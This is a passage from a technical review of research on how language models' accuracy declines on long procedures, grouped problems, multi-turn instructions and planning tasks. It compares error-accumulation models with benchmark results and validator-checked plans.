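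Dellibarda Varela and colleagues took the Tower of Hanoi result to mean that the problem lay in the structure of the puzzle, not the length of the output. Their experiment does rule out the explanation that the model ran out of space in a single answer. But the model still had to make 255 correct moves in total, so small errors that add up could also explain the failure.

The result of giving the models an algorithm can also be interpreted in more than one way. If a model already knows the method but fails because it makes mistakes applying it, telling it the method again won't help. The evidence from Checker Jumping is even weaker, because the algorithm in that prompt was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the right moves itself.

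### Why the curve looks steeper in disks than in moves

Part of the apparent collapse comes from measuring difficulty by the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If every move has the same independent chance of being right, doubling the number of moves squares the accuracy. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would solve 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as further disks are added, with no change in its error rate per move.

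DeepSeek-R1's scores are compatible with this. An accuracy of 18.2% at eight disks implies about 3.3% at nine. At that rate, all 25 attempts would fail about 43% of the time, so a score of zero would not be surprising.

Squaring also limits the drop in accuracy from one extra disk to about 25 points, from 50% to 25%. A larger drop would be evidence that the error rate is not constant or that the errors are not independent, provided there were enough attempts to rule out chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have exceeded this limit. Shojaee and colleagues say that models scored above 50% on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with roughly 100 moves, and that Claude was near zero from eight disks. If the first figure applies to Claude at seven disks, its accuracy fell by about 50 points with one extra disk, twice the limit.

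### Small errors that add up until they cross a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, proposed an explanation in which errors accumulate but accuracy can still fall suddenly. It concerns tasks such as arithmetic, where a model repeats a simple operation on a long string of digits or other symbols. Each step requires only a few earlier tokens. To add two numbers, for example, the model needs one digit from each and the carry.

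Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens, gives a little weight to tokens it should ignore, and a longer text has more of them. Because the tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, these errors can add up instead of cancelling out. The typical total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task.

A small total error doesn't change the output, because the model has to output a whole token and picks the one closest to its internal result, just as 6.9 rounds to 7. The output is wrong only when the error is large enough to bring another token closer. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% while the typical error is well below this threshold, then drops quickly as the typical error approaches it.

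To turn this into a formula, Raju and Netrapalli consider the largest error in each attempt. They split it into *q* independent parts, each of which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ*c*, where *c* is the length of the task. The whole answer is right if the squares of these parts add up to less than τ², where τ is the threshold. The probability of this is

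*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

The symbols mean the following:

- *a* is the accuracy, or the share of attempts in which the entire output is right.
- *c* is the length of the task, such as the number of digits or moves.
- *r* is a noise rate, equal to *q*σ²/τ². It is larger when attention is less precise or the threshold is lower.
- *q* is the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, which depends on how many wrong tokens compete with the right one.
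- γ(*s*, *y*) is the lower incomplete gamma function, the integral of *t*ˢ⁻¹*e*⁻ᵗ from *t* = 0 to *t* = *y*.
- Γ(*s*) is the gamma function, which is the same integral taken to infinity. Dividing one by the other gives a number between 0 and 1.

When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), which the table below uses with *r* = 0.0001. The last column shows the accuracy that constant, independent errors would give if their rate were set to match the formula at length 100.

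| Length | Threshold formula | Constant, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

A benchmark that stopped at length 50 would show almost nothing wrong. An evaluator who saw 98% there and assumed independent errors would expect 96% at length 100 and 93% at length 200, but the formula gives 63% and 22%.

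For very long tasks, the decline slows down. When *x* is small, 1 − exp(−*x*) is close to *x*, so in this example the accuracy is close to 1/(*rc*²), or 10,000/*c*². Doubling the length then divides the accuracy by four. When *y* is small, γ(*s*, *y*) is close to *y*ˢ/*s*, so the accuracy for other values of *q* is approximately (*q*/(2*rc*²)) raised to the power *q*/2, divided by Γ(*q*/2 + 1). This falls in proportion to *c*⁻*ᵠ*. (The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2*q*, but the formula and the appendix give −*q*.) Independent errors produce an exponential decline, which is eventually much faster, so the two columns in the table cross at about length 1,000. By then, both accuracies are too low to be useful.

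The value of *q* determines how sudden the fall looks. Accuracy drops from 90% to 10% when a task becomes 4.7 times longer if *q* is 2, but only 1.6 times longer if *q* is 14. With constant, independent errors, the task would have to become about 22 times longer. The same mechanism can therefore produce either a fairly gradual loss or something close to a collapse.

### How well the formula fits

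Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking switched on. The models reversed lists, multiplied numbers, added decimal and binary numbers, and worked through long chains of small multiplications and additions. They also did the neighbour-free sums that Dziri and colleagues used, and a version of the Tower of Hanoi. Each model made about 200 attempts at most lengths, and the tests used about 200,000 prompts in total. The formula's curve fitted the results well in nearly every case, and the researchers report that a curve assuming constant, independent errors did not fit well.

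The Tower of Hanoi task was designed to leave the model very little to work out. The model had to list the first *c* moves for ten disks, using a rule given in the prompt. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the rightmost 1, whose position counting from the right tells you which disk to move, from smallest to largest. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The disks had scrambled labels so that the model couldn't recite a solution from its training data.

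Accuracy still fell the way Shojaee and colleagues had seen. The best-fitting *q* was about 3 for all three models. With that *q*, accuracy drops from 90% to 10% when the number of moves grows about 3.3 times, which takes less than two extra disks in the original puzzle. A single extra disk can lower accuracy by up to 57 points, so the formula could account for a drop as steep as Claude's. The formula is also consistent with the experiment in which Shojaee and colleagues turned off randomness, because the errors arise before the model chooses a token.

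The fitted values also imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly, whereas GPT-4 scored 4%. Its accuracy falls to about 50% when one of the numbers has 12 digits. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemini had thinking switched on and a method in its prompt, but accuracy clearly starts to decline at greater lengths than it did in 2023.

The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, and the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their assumption that one slightly imprecise procedure produces all the answers. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and spelled out each operation on the digits. The model's accuracy then followed the formula's curve, but the best-fitting *q* was only 0.56, which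 is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

There is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the mechanism behind it. The researchers measured whether answers were right but did not measure errors in the models' attention. A version of the formula in which those errors partly cancel out fitted the data about as well, and the researchers preferred their own version mainly because its values of *q* were easier to interpret. The formula also doesn't explain why reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

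One experiment tested more directly whether models fail because they look at the wrong digits. If they do, labelling the digits should help. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write each number as a polynomial, so that every digit carried a marker for its place, and then multiply the polynomials. According to the fitted curves, the length at which the model was right half the time rose from about 8 digits to about 17, which was better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the steps of the calculation, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

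### Failures to carry out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Tower of Hanoi with a different argument. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In their view, models that make many correct moves from the start must already have the plan, so their later mistakes are failures of execution.

The running-total task tests execution alone, because the prompt supplies both the plan and the numbers. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, as one would expect if small differences in error rate compound. A single-step test would have missed most of this difference.

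Increasing model size did not stop models from making more mistakes after seeing earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they became less accurate as the researchers added wrong answers to it. Asking models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem either.

With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards these models for getting the task right may make them less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. The models also work out each new turn afresh, and their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also helped models without thinking.

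This effect can't explain a sudden drop in an exact-match score, because a run fails at its first mistake. It does matter to someone who would accept a mostly correct result, because one mistake makes the rest of the work less reliable.

Among models with thinking, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The differences are more informative than the absolute numbers because all four models came out in 2025. An 18-fold difference would be surprising if they had been up against a fixed limit on reasoning.

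Sinha and colleagues point out that their task is much simpler than real work, which involves many possible actions and may have several good plans. Their results therefore support the view that execution failures alone can ruin a long task, but not the stronger view that models never fail at planning.

### Results from 2026

Newer models can handle longer procedures, but their accuracy still falls, sometimes abruptly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was high on easy puzzles and dropped rapidly beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%. Some wrong solutions were fluent and confident, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

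Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, while one that relied on rules of thumb would fail abruptly. The Tower of Hanoi is a counterexample. A model that followed the algorithm, with slips at a constant rate as its only errors, would also show a steep drop in accuracy as disks were added. The researchers' own description of the puzzle includes the calculation that shows this. They define the collapse point as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest. Any declining curve has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that the model's reasoning has changed.

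*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) measured how many levels of logical deduction models could handle. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after 10 levels. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with the leading model until 12 levels, got much worse between 14 and 16, and was close to guessing at 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until 16 levels, then declined at 20 to 22.

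If each level adds about the same number of steps, these drops are too steep to come from independent errors at a constant rate. They could fit either a threshold for accumulated error or a real breakdown in reasoning. The questions fit well within the models' input limits, but most models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, so output limits may again explain some of the failures. A wrong answer to a question with two possible answers also gives the user very little to check.

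Strict scoring can make partial progress look like total failure on practical tasks too. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 46 long command-line tasks and awards partial credit. Grok 4.5, the best model tested, earned 51% of the available credit on average but reached at least 95% on only 13 tasks. When the researchers required full credit, most models scored zero.

*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in simulated environments where agents try to make scientific discoveries. In trials on development versions of the tasks, the model solved most single questions and most short series of linked questions. It completed only 8 of 14 series with eight stages, while a scripted reference program completed 13. The sample is small, and these tasks require planning and memory as well as exact execution. But if each stage had the same independent chance of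 success, 8 out of 14 would correspond to about 93% per stage, which would look quite good on a test of single stages.

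## Problems solved one at a time and failed together

A model that can solve ten unrelated problems separately is often less accurate when they share a prompt. In a long procedure, an early mistake can spoil the steps that depend on it, but here no problem depends on the answer to another. Accuracy also falls when a user spreads one task over several messages instead of giving all the details at once.

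### Ten solved problems in one prompt

In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (October 2026), Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues tested each model only on problems it had already solved in three out of three separate attempts. They put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these problems in one prompt and graded each answer separately.

Three successes don't prove that a model always solves a problem. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed on all three attempts about half the time. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on single problems again in fresh runs and used that as the baseline.

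The problems came from eight datasets:

- OneWordQA, a set of simple factual questions
- StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that take a little common sense
- GSM8K, school word problems
- MATH-500, harder mathematics problems
- 1,000 integrals
- MMLU-Redux, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects
- GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions
- AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students

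Seven of the models were open and had 4 to 27 billion parameters. Four were Qwen models from Alibaba, and three were small models that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its larger model R1. The researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond.

Accuracy per problem fell on six of the eight datasets. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points when it answered ten GPQA-Diamond questions at a time, and the models trained on R1's reasoning lost the most. On the other two datasets, OneWordQA and StrategyQA, most models did slightly better when the questions were grouped. These questions need little reasoning, and the researchers suggest that models may overthink them when answering one at a time.

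Independent errors can't explain the drops, because they would lower the chance of getting all ten problems right but not the score per problem.

Running out of space wasn't the main cause either, since fewer than 1% of responses in most datasets reached the length limit. Answers in the wrong format were also fairly rare on average, except on AIME, where the grading software couldn't read 10.7% of responses, mostly because some answers were missing. But on MMLU-Redux, 44% of responses were unreadable for the worst combination of model and group size, and most of the unreadable responses came from R1 Qwen3 8B. That model's drop on MMLU-Redux, from 81.6% to 64.5% in groups of six, is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning got worse.

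### Less thinking about each problem

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit budgeting. When a prompt contains more problems, models write less intermediate text about each one, even though nobody has told them to save space. To measure this, the researchers labelled each problem, told the model to write the label whenever it turned to that problem, and counted the tokens that followed.

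If *T*(*k*) is the number of thinking tokens a model writes about a problem in a group of *k*, the results roughly followed

*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *kᵐ*

The median *m* was −0.54. At that value, each problem in a group of ten gets about 29% of the thinking it would get alone, so the model writes only about three times as much for ten problems as for one.

Thinking shrank by about the same proportion on short and long problems, but accuracy fell mostly on the problems that took the most thinking when solved alone. Suppose a model working on one problem at a time writes 1,000 tokens about an easy problem that needs only 200, and 8,000 about a hard one that needs 5,000. If it wrote 71% less about each in a group of ten, it would write 290 tokens about the easy problem, which is enough, but only 2,320 about the hard one.

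The table compares accuracy on all GPQA-Diamond questions, including those the models had not reliably solved before. The last column gives the change in total output per question, counting both the thinking and the answer.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in groups of six | Change in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −81% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 47.7% | 32.1% | −76% |
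| R1 Qwen3 8B | 60.8% | 48.1% | −74% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% | −68% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 53.4% | −67% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −18% |

The models that shortened their output the most lost the most accuracy. This fits the explanation, but the two strongest models shortened their output the least, so the pattern might partly reflect general ability.

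In a more direct test, the researchers gave a model one problem at a time and cut off its thinking at the length it had used for that problem in a group. Accuracy fell again, and the drop was again largest on problems that normally took long thinking. So a shortage of thinking can cause this kind of loss even when no other problems are in the prompt. The cut-off caused a larger drop than grouping did, probably because an abrupt stop is worse than a planned shortening. We therefore can't tell from this test how much of the original loss came from shorter thinking. A useful follow-up would test whether accuracy recovers when a model has to think as long about each problem in a group as it does alone.

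Thinking less can lower a model's accuracy by different amounts. The researchers compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B from three training stages, all of which shortened their thinking by similar amounts. The version from the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, lost much less accuracy than the other two.

### Competition problems in sequence

In April 2026, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues reported a similar loss in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, but explained it differently. Most of the study concerns scrambled text, but in one experiment the researchers gave models several ordinary AIME problems to solve in order and scored only the last one.

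All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, held up better, but the researchers tested them only on single problems and sequences of four.

Golikov and colleagues argue that a model's work on earlier problems draws its attention away from the current one. They measured attention in three of the open models as each worked on the fourth problem in a sequence. In the middle and later layers, 10% to 16.5% of attention went to the first three problems and the model's work on them.

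This shows that the models gave some attention to irrelevant text, but not that this attention caused the errors. The researchers didn't test whether reducing it restored accuracy. The share is also lower than one might expect, because the three earlier problems and their solutions would probably make up well over half of the text. Implicit budgeting could also explain the result. Li and colleagues found that most of their models did less reasoning on problems near the end of a group and lost more accuracy on them.

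### One instruction over several messages

In both of these experiments, the model had everything it needed from the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the details of a single task arrive one at a time. One of its word problems asks how long Jay will take to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight and gives the other facts in later messages.

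The researchers split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks in this way. The tasks included writing Python code, querying databases and summarising documents. A language model played the user and revealed at most one new detail per message. Fifteen models attempted every version ten times.

On average, models performed 39% worse when the details of an instruction were spread over a conversation than when they got the original instruction all at once. GPT-4.1's accuracy on database queries, for example, fell from 93% to 46%. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when the researchers listed all the separate details in one message.

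The researchers also measured best-case ability and variability separately. For each instruction, *aptitude* is the 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by about 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th-percentile score fell from 83 to 71, and its 10th-percentile score from 70 to 20.

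These measures may overstate how much of the loss is variability. Four of the six tasks were pass-or-fail, and on those the 90th-percentile score is 100 if at least two of the ten runs succeed. If a model goes from ten successes to five, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The result shows that models could often still do the task, but a user with only one conversation can't count on getting a successful one.

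Most of the loss appeared as soon as an instruction was split across two messages. The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight parts. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 to 38 with two parts, then more slowly to 19 with eight. This looks more like one large drop than the gradual loss that models show on long procedures. However, the instructions were more complex than average, which may have made the first drop larger.

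Models often gave a complete answer before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer. Repeating the details helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it had the full instruction from the start, 59% in ordinary conversations, and 77% when a final message restated everything. Unreliability was still around 30 points with the models' randomness set to its minimum.

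Simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones, who may change their minds or never supply a missing detail. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) argue in the final version of their paper that this probably made their results underestimate the problem. They add that the scoring favoured conversations, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

### Results on newer models

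Newer models seem to do somewhat better. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same method on 750 questions that require several linked facts. The ten models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and much older ones. Scores were 17% lower in conversation when models answered from memory, and 11.7% lower on average when they could use retrieved documents. With documents, best-case scores fell by only 1.9 points, but unreliability rose by 47%.

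The smaller losses don't necessarily mean models have improved, because the questions were different and many of the models were old. Rewording also mattered more here. Of the 4.0 points models lost when answering from memory, 2.5 came from rewording the question and only 1.5 from spreading it over several messages.

A large loss is not inevitable. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average with retrieved documents, though its unreliability nearly doubled.

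### Why ordinary benchmarks miss these losses

Most benchmarks present one complete problem at a time, so they never create the conditions in which these losses occur. Adding more questions of the same kind would measure performance on single problems more precisely, but not performance on several problems given together or in a conversation. Even some tests that use conversations miss the loss, because the model can complete the task in each message without combining details from earlier ones.

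Single-problem scores can also mislead someone choosing between models. In Handa and Azad's experiment, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma-4-31B on complete questions, but the two were about equal in conversation.

The errors can also go unnoticed. In a conversation, for example, a model's early guess at missing details can look like a finished answer.

Researchers can test for these losses using existing problems. Li and colleagues combined them, and Laban and colleagues estimate that splitting 100 instructions takes about three hours of manual work. The problem has also drawn researchers' attention. The experiment's code page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, lists a best paper award from ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

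### Ability or effort

The loss on grouped problems seems to be largely about effort. The models could solve the problems separately, had plenty of room to write more, and wrote less anyway. Li and colleagues also showed that the right grouping can avoid the loss. When they kept fragile problems in small groups or on their own and put the others in larger groups, models used about 43% fewer tokens on average than when they solved every problem separately, with no overall loss of accuracy. (This average leaves out AIME, where nearly every problem had to stay on its own.)

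The researchers don't know why models shorten their thinking, so calling it a choice would go too far. Training clearly affects it. Qwen3 8B and R1 Qwen3 8B share an architecture, but the R1-trained version cut its thinking much more on later problems, which a limit built into the architecture would not explain. Adding unrelated problems also doesn't increase the number of serial steps any one of them requires. But shorter thinking gives a model fewer serial steps, so it could fail a problem that needs many steps because it stopped too soon.

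Effort explains less of the loss in conversations. The two reasoning models in the original experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, and their longer answers may have added more wrong assumptions. Starting over with all the details in one message usually restores performance, so the models can do the underlying task. They are worse at waiting for missing information and at revising an early answer when that information arrives.

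## Plans that look right and break a rule

Each action in a plan changes the situation the next action starts from, so a single illegal action can ruin an otherwise sensible plan. The plan may look just as good to a reader.

### Checking a plan move by move

A planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which change the situation. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write a task as ⟨*S*, *A*, γ, *s*₀, *G*⟩:

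- *S* is the set of possible states, and *s*₀ is the starting state.
- *A* is the set of actions.
- γ(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from action *a* in state *s*. It has no value if the rules forbid *a* in that state.
- *G* is the set of states that satisfy the goal.

A plan is valid only if γ has a value at every step and the final state is in *G*.

Blocksworld is the classic small example. A hand moves blocks one at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. Suppose C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

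| Move | Valid plan | Invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Lift C off A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Put C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Pick up A |
| 4 | Put B on C | Put A on B |
| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up B |
| 6 | Put A on B | Put B on C |

The second plan fails at move 5 because A is now on top of B. Yet it contains the same six moves as the valid plan, including both placements that the goal requires.

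A validator is a program that replays a plan from the starting state. According to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), the standard validator, VAL, checks the preconditions of every action, checks the goal at the end, and identifies the first action whose preconditions fail. Here, that would be move 5.

A person who skimmed the second plan could easily accept it. To find the error, they would have to track where every block is after each move, the same task the model got wrong. Asking another language model to judge the plan doesn't avoid the problem. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) warns that a judge may be unable to solve the task itself, and so may not recognise a wrong solution.

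Plans often fail because they include an illegal action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four older models, including GPT-4o, with six prompting methods. Depending on the prompt, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action, and these plans made up 89% of the failures. Plans that obeyed every rule but missed the goal were much rarer. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning, so these rates don't describe current systems.

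### From PlanBench to competition planners

The best-known early test of planning in language models is *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). In a later version of the paper, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 small Blocksworld problems. The researchers then changed the vocabulary but kept the rules, so "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%, and to 2% when random strings replaced the words. An ordinary planning program would treat all three versions as the same problem. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had probably been matching patterns rather than reasoning.

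They also tried a looser check that ignored preconditions. The invalid plan in the table above would pass it, but GPT-4 still failed many problems, so illegal moves accounted for only some of its failures.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did far better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that it solved 97.8% of the same 600 problems and 52.8% of the version with misleading words. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. Its score on the shorter problems was a poor predictor of this drop.

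In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They wrote 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. For comparison, they ran LAMA, a widely used classical planner, and two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Scorpion Maidu did better than the other winner. Each planner had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

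| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

After the renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still recognise four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped it there. It never recognised the other four, yet it lost only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved in them before, the same net loss as in the four it recognised.

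Renaming doesn't change the number of moves a plan needs, so serial depth alone can't explain why it lowers scores. It may make each step harder, since the model can't rely on what the words normally mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more intermediate text on the renamed tasks. The effect can also be gradual. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% when every term was renamed. The model never refused a task, but it produced more malformed plans and illegal moves.

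The totals in the table don't show two differences between Gemini and the planners. The first is that they do well in different domains. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, but only 16 in Rovers, where several vehicles divide up scientific work. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30 in Spanner and 31 in Rovers.

Classical planners and language models also fail differently. A classical planner that can't solve a task within its limits returns no plan, so the failure is obvious, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues could discard invalid plans because they had a validator, but a user without one would have to find them by hand.

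Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. A model whose errors were independent and equally likely at every step would have to get about 99.96% of steps right to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. Length seems to matter more in some puzzles than others. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and found that performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves.

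### Goals that no plan can reach

If a goal is impossible, any complete plan for it is wrong. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. o1-preview labelled the problem unsolvable in 27% of cases, returned an empty plan in 19%, and wrote a full plan in the other 54%. The older models in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 runs. A benchmark with only solvable tasks can't detect this silent error.

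Recognising an impossible goal may take a different ability from checking single moves. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some asked whether an action was allowed or what it would change, while others asked which situations were reachable. Treating the chance of a correct answer as the product of two separate chances, one for each ability, fitted the results best. This means that strength in one ability could not fully make up for weakness in the other. Using larger models or chain of thought improved answers about single moves but did little for questions about what was reachable. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, so the largest systems may behave differently.

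### Gradual loss and near-collapse on the same task

Performance on the same task can decline gradually in one model and nearly collapse in another. In *AgentEscapeBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built 270 virtual escape rooms in which an agent has to call software tools, such as a decryption program, and feed their results into later tools. Difficulty is the number of linked tools and items, from 5 to 25. An agent succeeds only if it submits the correct final value.

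All 16 models did worse as the rooms got larger. Only three models attempted the hardest level.

| Difficulty | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 95% | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 83% | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% | 70% | 53% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92% | 83% | 83% | 60% | 13% |

Claude lost 30 points from the easiest level to the hardest, and Gemini lost 78. Someone who stopped testing at level 15 would have rated Gemini slightly higher.

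The baseline of constant, independent errors helps separate the two patterns. If each tool or item had the same chance of going wrong, the success rate at level 25 would equal the rate at level 20 raised to the power 1.25. That predicts 65% for Claude and 46% for GPT-5.4, close to their actual scores, but 53% for Gemini, which scored 13%. The difficulty scale doesn't explain Gemini's drop either, since the minimum number of tool calls rises by only about nine per level, at least up to level 20.

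Level 25 had only 30 rooms, of which Gemini solved 4 and Claude solved 18. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but those rooms might share some feature that Gemini handles badly. Agents also had a limited number of steps, and Gemini may have run out more often, since at level 20 it made about 151 tool calls per room while Claude made about 101. But GPT-5.4 made about 214 and held up much better than Gemini at the next level.

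The decline looks quite different under a partial-credit score. At level 25, Gemini still solved 74% of the sub-problems in an average room, compared with 82% for Claude and 71% for GPT-5.4. Gemini solved slightly more sub-problems than GPT-5.4 but finished fewer than a third as many rooms.

Guo and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to agents losing track of earlier results. They measured how often the inputs to a tool came from the earlier steps that were supposed to supply them. For most models, the figure was 77% to 90% at level 5. By level 20, the highest was Gemini's, at only 53%. Even this more detailed measure did not indicate that Gemini would do so much worse than Claude at level 25.

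### Permutation puzzles and the case for an architectural limit

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that failures like these come from the transformer architecture itself. In their main experiment, models had to rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. They estimate that models become unreliable after 19 to 31 exact steps, depending on the model, and say that models should then hand the work to a tool.

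Accuracy was 78% on puzzles that needed 10 steps and 34% on those that needed 30. This is gradual loss, but it speeds up, because a constant error rate would have left accuracy at about 47% after 30 steps. The researchers explain this with an error rate that rises as the model writes more. For GPT-4o, they put the rate at 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every step. The chance of getting *m* steps right is then at most

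exp(−0.02*m* − 0.0005*m*(*m* + 1))

which is 50% at 22 steps.

The researchers also analysed 2,847 failed attempts. The most common mistake, in 35% of them, was to lose track of which item was where. In another 27%, the model applied a move incorrectly, and in 21% it stopped too early. These findings support the view that state tracking is a weakness, but they don't show that the architecture causes it.

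The main evidence for an architectural cause is that fine-tuning a model on 5,000 correct solutions improved its accuracy by only 3.2 points. But the model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small, and the researchers accept that they would need larger models and more data to distinguish limited capacity from too little training. Their main results also list fine-tuned scores for closed models such as Claude 4.5 Opus, which seems to contradict their statement that the fine-tuning result comes from one open model.

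Different models also tended to fail on the same puzzles, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. Shared architecture could cause this, but so could similar training data or differences in puzzle difficulty. Allowing for the number of steps reduced the correlation to 0.73, though puzzles can differ in other ways too.

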